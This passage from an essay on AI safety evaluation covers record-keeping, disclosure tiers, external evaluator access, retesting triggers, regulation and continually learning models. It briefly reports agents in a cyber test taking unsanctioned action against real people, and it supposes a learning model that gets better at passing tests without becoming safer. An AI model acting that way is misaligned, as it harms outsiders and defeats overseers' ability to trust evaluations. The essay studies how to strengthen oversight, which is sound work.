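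Good records are therefore worth more than they seem to be while a model is available. They should include:

- the version identifier that the tester requested and the one the provider returned, with the date, time, account and type of access
- the safeguards that were on, the system prompt, the settings and the version of the harness
- every prompt and complete reply, including tool calls, errors, retries and abandoned runs
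- the scoring rules, the identity of the grader, its verdict on each reply and the reasons for any exclusions

Mossel adds that many assistants carry summaries from one chat to another, so the transcript of a single chat may leave out part of what the model was given. Abandoned runs can also affect a reported result. An infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth attempt at Zero Energy, so its result is 11 out of 11 or 11 out of 12, depending on whether that attempt counts. AISI disclosed the fault, so readers can decide whether to count the attempt.

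In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies and recorded the target model, judge, type of access and number of attempts allowed for each attack result. When a study omitted these details, they kept only a narrower claim without the numbers. This is a sensible rule for anyone reading old test results.

### Keeping retired versions

Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to keep access to replaced model versions so that they can repeat earlier tests. Providers only partly allow this. Outsiders can test a snapshot that OpenAI has shut down only if the company agrees to provide dedicated capacity. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. That makes it possible to rerun tests later, but does not give outsiders the right to do so.

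Rerunning a test of a service would require the provider to keep the old system prompt, classifiers and inference software as well as the weights.

### Full publication or three tiers

A team including the mathematician Terence Tao tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, on 67 research problems. Mossel, who demands that code, data, weights and transcripts be public, praises the choice of problems and the time limit but objects that the team did not publish the full history of prompts and failures or the total computing used.

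His standard suits claims of novelty, but it would be a bad rule for claims about dangerous abilities. A developer that published the weights of a model able to break into company networks would give attackers a copy without filters.

In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), Vishwarupe, Flechais and two other Oxford computer scientists propose that NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, require a *claim inventory* in every paper that calls a leading model safe enough or its safeguards adequate. The inventory would list each safety claim, the materials needed to check it, and any uncertainty from limited access or later changes to the model. A scope statement would specify which version of the model was tested, which safeguards and tools were present, and whether the testing was done offline or in real use.

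The strength of the claim then depends on how much the authors disclose:

| Disclosure | Who can check the evidence | What the authors may claim |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone, using the published prompts, code, scoring rules and version identifiers | An ordinary empirical result |
| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors, while the public gets a summary | A strong but qualified result |
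| Restricted | Nobody outside, though the authors must explain why | Background only, and never that a model is below a danger threshold |

Suppose the company with the phishing assistant keeps its 500 requests secret. If a panel examines them, the company may claim a compliance rate of at most 1 in 100, but must also report the panel's reservations. If the company shows them to nobody, it may mention that its staff counted 5 compliant replies, but may not use this count to justify a release.

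Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate the controlled tier with an invented test of 2,400 prompts about weapons. The panel accepts the claim but notes that the grading model disagreed with human graders on about 8 per cent of a sample, and that the analysis had not allowed for this. This is only a caveat in their example, but it could invalidate a claim that 1 in 100 replies is harmful, since the grader's errors might outnumber the harmful replies.

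The tiers measure how well other people can check a test, not how severe it was, so a secret test can still be excellent. Developers may train later models on published prompts, so controlled disclosure may be better for a test that somebody wants to reuse, even when the prompts are harmless.

A larger weakness is that NeurIPS has authority only over the papers it publishes. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies want the legitimacy of peer review. But their main example of inadequate disclosure, the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, draws on reports that Anthropic published itself, so the proposed rule would not have applied to them. Regulators or large customers could adopt the same tiers and would have more power to enforce them.

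### Wider access for evaluators

Disclosure helps outsiders check tests that developers have already run, but they also need access to run their own. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to give external evaluators "appropriate" access without defining the word. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels:

1. Evaluators get black-box access, including a version without safety training, the model's written reasoning and the ability to switch off classifiers. They also get basic information about the model. This might be enough for a minor update.
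2. They can also fine-tune the model, see token probabilities and read detailed descriptions of the developer's tests. This would suit a model with much greater abilities than its predecessor.
3. They get full access to the model's internal workings and the complete internal test reports. This might be justified when a decision to release depends on the result.

They think companies can clearly reach the second level. As of January 2026, they knew of no external evaluator who had tried full white-box methods on a closed model.

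Short access periods also limit what external evaluators can test. The EU code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but external evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week, they can find obvious problems but can seldom design new tests or repeat failed ones.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that during a longer evaluation of 20 days, the developer may change the model so much that the evaluators end up testing something other than what it releases. One remedy would be to give the tested version and the release version the same tasks shortly before release and apply an equivalence test. If the test can't rule out a difference larger than the margin, the evaluators should not extend their findings to the released version.

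### Security, cost and independence

The security objection is that evaluators could leak or misuse what they learn. For example, they may be able to work out details of a model's design from token probabilities. Charnock and colleagues respond well to the fear of leaks. They reply that evaluators can work through an API without holding the weights, and that companies can use temporary accounts, activity logs and confidentiality agreements.

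In July 2026 AISI found that agents in one of its own cyber tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. OpenAI counts 19 such events, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol, in a test with live internet access and that model's classifiers switched off. So even a trustworthy evaluator can cause harm by accident. Running the test offline, as AISI did with Zero Energy, is safer but gives the model fewer resources than a real attacker would have.

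The cost of computing is a weaker objection. At the median price of $168 per run, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs would have cost about $2,000. Expert time is scarcer. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, and developers have to assign staff to supervise outside evaluators.

Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that their panel of five to seven people would need 40 to 60 hours per paper, or 200 to 300 hours for a pilot of five papers. That is about 6 to 12 hours per member for each paper, whereas one evaluator working 20 eight-hour days has 160 hours. The panel could reanalyse records and spot a missing control, but it could hardly repeat a large test, so its approval should count only as a check of the evidence.

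Independence is harder to secure, because few people understand these tests and many of them have worked with the companies. Vishwarupe and colleagues would exclude reviewers who have written a paper with the authors in the past five years or recently received money from the company. These rules would reduce favouritism but also shrink the already small pool of reviewers.

Institutes that rely on voluntary access face a different pressure, since a company could refuse to cooperate after an unwelcome report. OpenAI evidently kept cooperating after AISI published its findings on GPT-6 Astra in September, because AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra for its December report. That is only one case, though, and a legal right of access would protect evaluators better than a company's goodwill.

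## How long a test result remains evidence

AISI found that GPT-6 Astra attacked software outside its task in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs. That finding will remain true of the tested version under AISI's conditions, but by December 2026 AISI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra. Anyone who cites the older figure as evidence about the newer model needs a *bridging assumption*, which connects the tested system to the system the claim is about. Here, the assumption would be that GPT-6.2 Astra is about as likely as GPT-6 Astra to make such an attack.

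### Carrying a result over to a new version

Some assumptions used to apply a test result to a later version are safer than others. Developers try to keep or improve a model's abilities, so a successor can probably do most of what its predecessor could. If one version can break into a network, that is fair evidence that the next one can too. A failure is much weaker evidence about the next version, which is likely to be more capable. Evidence that a model has a dangerous ability therefore tends to stay valid longer than evidence that it lacks one. Habits such as refusing can change in either direction. In March 2023, GPT-4 wrote out its working when asked, but by June it had largely stopped.

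Suppose the company with the phishing assistant sends version A 5,000 random requests and counts 25 compliant replies, a rate of 0.5 per cent. At the 95 per cent level, this rules out a true rate above about 0.7 per cent, so version A keeps the promise of at most 1 in 100. The company then releases version B and wants to rely on the same test. It has to assume that

rate of version B ≤ rate of version A + 0.3 percentage points

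The claim that B is less than 0.3 percentage points worse than A is a claim about an equivalence margin, and checking it takes many requests. If both versions really comply 0.5 per cent of the time, the tester needs about 6,800 requests to each version for an 80 per cent chance of confirming the claim. If she ignored A and tested B against the 1 per cent limit, she would need only about 2,000. When a full test takes few requests, it is better to repeat it than to justify a bridging assumption.

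When a full test takes months, a small repeat trial may be all that is possible before the next release. It is most informative when it uses cases where a change would be easiest to detect. While version A is still available, the tester can collect 100 borderline requests, each of which it complies with about half the time. Suppose version B's odds of complying are 2.33 times as high on every request. Compliance with the borderline requests then rises from 50 to 70 per cent, and the tester has a 99 per cent chance of counting at least 59 compliant replies, enough to reject "no change" at the 5 per cent level. On ordinary requests, compliance rises only from 0.5 to about 1.2 per cent, and a test on a random sample of 100 would detect that increase about 11 per cent of the time.

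The borderline requests are useful only if version B has changed in much the same way on all requests. They would not reveal that it had become compliant only in Finnish. The tester should therefore add some random requests, and treat a clean result as support only for the claim that nothing has changed drastically.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

Slow experiments on people depend most on bridging assumptions, because new models are released before the results are ready. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether language models help novices with the laboratory work needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025. Of these, 76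 were randomly assigned to a group that could use the internet without AI, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Nobody taught the participants the procedures, and the staff who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

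Even for the models of mid-2025, this is weak evidence that AI made no difference, since the interval includes a rate more than two and a half times as high with AI as without it. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. At the rates they observed, they estimate the trial had only 36 per cent power to detect a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI did better at growing cells (68.8 against 55.3 per cent), though the difference was not quite statistically significant. The researchers also analysed all the tasks together, using an analysis they designed after seeing the results, and estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

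The models changed during the trial. Participants got GPT-5 on 7 August, about two weeks before the end, and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, in the final week. The result therefore applies to having access to whatever the three companies offered that summer, rather than to any single version.

Hong and colleagues published the trial on 18 February 2026, six months after the last session. To apply the result to the models then on sale, a reader had to assume that those models gave no better laboratory advice than the previous summer's, that novices had not become better at getting advice from them, and that nobody had built more helpful tools around them. Hong and colleagues doubt all three assumptions, pointing to newer biology models that make fewer errors and to people's growing familiarity with AI. They warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst-case risk from leading models.

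An evaluator could use the trial's records to check the assumption about advice cheaply. Participants with AI struggled to assemble DNA because the models often gave them wrong sequences and reagents. The evaluator could send the saved questions to a new model and have biologists mark the old and new answers without knowing which model wrote each. If the new model usually chose the right materials, the old result would no longer be reliable evidence about it. If it made the same mistakes, the old result would gain some support, although today's novices might ask better questions.

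Good written answers would not show how many novices would now succeed in the laboratory. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that much of the difficulty lay in skills that are hard to learn from text. Measuring the new completion rate would require another trial. A trial of the core tasks would need about 210 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 15 per cent. A trial of cell culture alone would need about 52 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a rise from 55 to 80 per cent, but the result would apply only to cell culture.

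### METR's trials of experienced programmers

METR repeated a slow experiment, and the result changed direction. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the original trial, which involved 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks from those projects, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI for each one. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

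The programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, although they had expected it to cut their working time by 24 per cent and afterwards believed it had saved them 20 per cent. Becker and colleagues warned that future models might well speed up the same people on the same kind of work.

A second trial began in August 2025. METR (2026) paid 57 programmers, including 10 from the original trial, to do more than 800 tasks under the same kind of random assignment.

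| Trial and group | Programmers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, from the original trial | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, newly recruited | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both intervals from late 2025 include zero, so neither group's result shows by itself that AI saved time. But the results are good evidence that the old figure no longer applied. If these are 95 per cent intervals and the estimates are independent, chance alone would produce a gap as wide as that between 19 per cent longer and 18 per cent shorter only about 2 per cent of the time. This figure is rough because ten people contributed to both estimates.

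Better models may not fully explain the change. The programmers had also gained experience with AI, they brought different tasks, and METR had cut their pay from $150 to $50 an hour. These differences matter to someone who wants to credit the improvement to a particular model, but they matter little to an employer who wants to know what AI tools do for programmers now.

METR considers the new estimates unreliable because programmers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30 and 50 per cent of those who did said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Others ran several AI agents at once and found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

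When programmers withhold the tasks on which AI helps most, the trial underestimates how much time AI saves. Suppose AI cuts the time a programmer needs by 10 per cent on half of her tasks and by 50 per cent on the other half, and all the tasks would take equally long without it. The true saving is 30 per cent, but if she withholds two fifths of the tasks in the second half, the trial will find a saving of only 25 per cent. If the keenest users of AI also stay out of the trial, the estimate for programmers in general falls further. METR therefore thinks the true saving was probably larger than it measured.

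*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) starts from an overall saving of about 6 per cent and raises it to about 20 per cent by making deliberately generous assumptions about the missing tasks and people. The higher figure is better read as a test of how much selection could matter than as a best guess.

Selection may have affected the original trial too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant admits holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The participant also thought it would be a mistake to cite the slowdown three months later.

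People kept citing the original result and sometimes misreported the follow-up. *Vibe Coding*, a review from August 2026, states that the follow-up left the original group's estimate "essentially unchanged", but the estimate had gone from 19 per cent longer to 18 per cent shorter. METR's wording may have contributed to the error, since it called the new result "a speedup of -18%". Anyone citing an old result should give its date and state its direction in words.

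Surveys are quicker than trials but do not replace them. In early 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much AI had increased the value of their work (METR, 2026). The median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. For March 2025, the median respondent estimated 1.3 times, although the programmers METR timed that spring worked more slowly with AI. These results don't directly contradict each other, because the two groups did different work and the questions measured different things, but the programmers METR timed had also been sure that AI was saving them time.

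METR is considering several new designs. If it gave everyone fixed tasks, nobody could withhold the ones best suited to AI, and it could set the same tasks again for later models. But the study would be less realistic, because the programmers would no longer be doing their own work. Assigning each programmer to work only with AI or only without it would also stop them from withholding tasks, but it would probably drive away more of the keenest AI users and would need a larger sample.

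### When to test again

The simplest rule is to retest at fixed intervals, such as every six months, because nobody has to notice a change or decide whether it matters. But OpenAI updated chat-latest every seven to nine weeks in the second half of 2026, so a test every six months would miss most versions of that service. A fixed version does not need retesting for what it does under the original conditions, but its risks can still grow. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that people may discover new attacks or build better software around a model whose own abilities have not changed.

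Another approach is to retest when something specific happens. Each *trigger* misses some changes:

- *More training compute.* A developer can measure this easily, but a new harness can transform a model's results without any further training, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3.
- *New tools or permissions.* This covers changes to what a model can reach. It would not have covered the instruction to keep replies short that made Claude Code worse in April 2026.
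- *A detected change in behaviour.* This can reveal changes that nobody announced, provided that the monitor is sensitive enough. A rare fault, such as Anthropic's misrouted requests, can easily go unnoticed.

Small changes can also add up without triggering a retest. Suppose a developer retests whenever training compute has quadrupled, and each of five releases uses 1.5 times as much as the one before. If the developer compares each release only with the previous one, it will never retest, although the fifth uses 7.6 times as much compute as the original. It should instead compare each new version with the last one that had a full test.

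A third approach is to decide in advance which changes need which tests. A plan for the phishing assistant might look like this:

| Change | Test before release | Result that stops the release |
|---|---|---|
| Faster inference software, same weights | 100 borderline requests | 59 or more compliant replies |
| New weights, same tools | 1,000 random requests | 16 or more compliant replies |
| Ability to send e-mails | A new test in which the assistant can send messages inside a simulation | A limit fixed before the test |
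| Anything else | A full assessment | Any breach of the company's published limits |

As with preregistration, the company commits to the plan before it has a reason to call an inconvenient change minor. But the plan is useful only if its list is good, and the last row has to cover any change the company did not foresee.

### What regulators and developers require

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) combines intervals with triggers. Its safety chapter applies to signatories whose models pose what EU law calls systemic risk. These developers promise to run lighter tests throughout a model's life, at points set by factors such as "time, training compute, development stages, user access, inference compute, and/or affordances". (Affordances are what a model has the means to do, for example through its tools.) They must also explain in a report to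 the EU's AI Office why each model's risks are acceptable.

Developers have to update that report if they have "reasonable grounds to believe" that the justification "has been materially undermined". The code's examples include "further post-training, access to additional tools, or increase in inference compute", serious incidents, and developments that undermine the external validity of earlier tests. Because of that last example, a report that relied on the biology trial might need an update if better models had come out elsewhere. A developer that deliberately changes the model must finish a full assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must send an update at least every six months unless one of three exceptions applies, such as when the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report.

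Developers need not repeat parts of an earlier assessment "that are still appropriate", so the code allows bridging assumptions. It also guards against excuses by requiring each report to describe the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which its justification would no longer hold.

The main weakness is that the code attaches no number to the word "materially" and leaves the first judgment to the developer. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, still considers the chapter far stricter than current industry practice. A six-month cycle also favours quick tests. Hong and colleagues published nearly eight months after their first session, so a developer that started a similar trial on the day of one report could not use the published result in the next.

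Developers' own safety frameworks are mostly vaguer. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 of them against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 per cent. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important decisions, which makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its word. Some companies had also weakened their commitments without explaining why. The scores measure only written commitments, so a company may do more testing than it promises, but outsiders cannot hold it to the extra tests. METR publishes a template that would be easier to enforce, in which a developer specifies in advance when it will run lighter or full evaluations.

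The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) comes closest to the third approach. Since December 2022, US law has let makers of medical devices, including software, submit a *predetermined change control plan* when they apply to sell a product. In its guidance for software that uses AI, the FDA asks makers to describe the planned changes, provide a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can introduce those changes without a new application if it follows the protocol. A significant change outside the plan still needs the FDA's approval.

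The FDA's approach of approving a plan for changes in advance suits a program that looks for tumours in scans. Its maker can say beforehand that it will retrain the program on images from new scanners, and how accurate the result must be. The approach suits a general-purpose model less well, because nobody can list all the abilities the next version might gain. Its most useful feature for AI models may be that somebody other than the developer approves the plan before any changes happen. The EU code would be stronger if the AI Office had to agree in advance on which changes count as material.

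### Models that learn while in use

All these rules assume that a model stays fixed between updates. In *continual learning*, a model's weights change as it works, for example whenever a user accepts or corrects its answer. This differs from remembering a user's name, which only adds text to the prompt. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains how such a model could gradually stop behaving as it did when tested. For example, a coding assistant that learns from users' satisfaction might come to refuse fewer requests because security researchers who complain about refusals often have good reasons. This could happen without anyone attacking the model or deciding to change it. As of January 2026, the Initiative thought that leading models were still some way from continual learning on this scale.

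The EU code would be hard to apply to such a model because it requires a full assessment before the release of "a deliberate change to a model". If every learning step counts as a deliberate change, the developer would have to assess the model thousands of times a day. If no step counts, the model could change completely without ever requiring a full assessment under that rule, and only the looser rules on material changes and six-monthly updates would apply.

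One answer is to give each test result an expiry date. Suppose a test rules out a compliance rate above u, the limit is L, and the rate grows by at most a fraction g each week. The result remains evidence that the model is within its limit for

ln(L/u) / ln(1 + g) weeks

A clean result on 600 requests rules out rates above 0.5 per cent. If the limit is 1 per cent and the rate grows by 3 per cent a week, that result lasts about 23 weeks. A clean result on 1,000 requests lasts about 41 weeks, and one on 300 requests expires at once. A larger test is therefore more precise and also lasts longer. However, the growth rate, g, is a guess until somebody has tested the model several times, and it may jump if the model's users change.

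The Initiative suggests four other responses but considers none fully developed. *Drift bounds* would require a new evaluation once a model had moved too far from its tested state. This avoids small changes adding up unnoticed, but someone has to choose a measure of distance. The measure used by Gao and colleagues only loosely predicted differences in accuracy, so a model could stay within a bound and still become more dangerous.

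Update logs would record what the model had learned. They would help investigators after an accident, but nobody could use them to rerun an old test unless the developer had also saved the weights. Requiring developers to save regular copies of the model seems more useful, because people can test and compare fixed versions. Saving copies becomes less practical if every customer's assistant learns separately. An auditor could then test a random sample of assistants and make a claim about all of them. If none of 300 failed, she could rule out a failure rate above about 1 per cent.

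*Compartmentalisation* would keep the parts of a system that make it safe separate from those that learn. This is easy for an external filter, which the developer can freeze. It is much harder inside a model because, as the Initiative points out, the same weights encode both safety training and everything else. Even a frozen filter could become less effective if the model learned to phrase harmful answers in ways nobody had tested.

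*Continuous certification* would replace a single approval with constant monitoring. Betting tests that remain valid through updates could detect a breach of a stated limit. But a model that learns from its conversations would also learn from the test, and might get better at passing tests without becoming safer. The tester can prevent this by testing a saved copy and deleting it afterwards, as long as she takes a new copy often enough to keep up with the model in use.

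The Initiative also hopes researchers will learn to check directly whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals survive each round of learning. This could give earlier warning than counting bad replies. But current methods mostly describe a model at one moment, and tools for tracking its mechanisms as they change are not yet mature.
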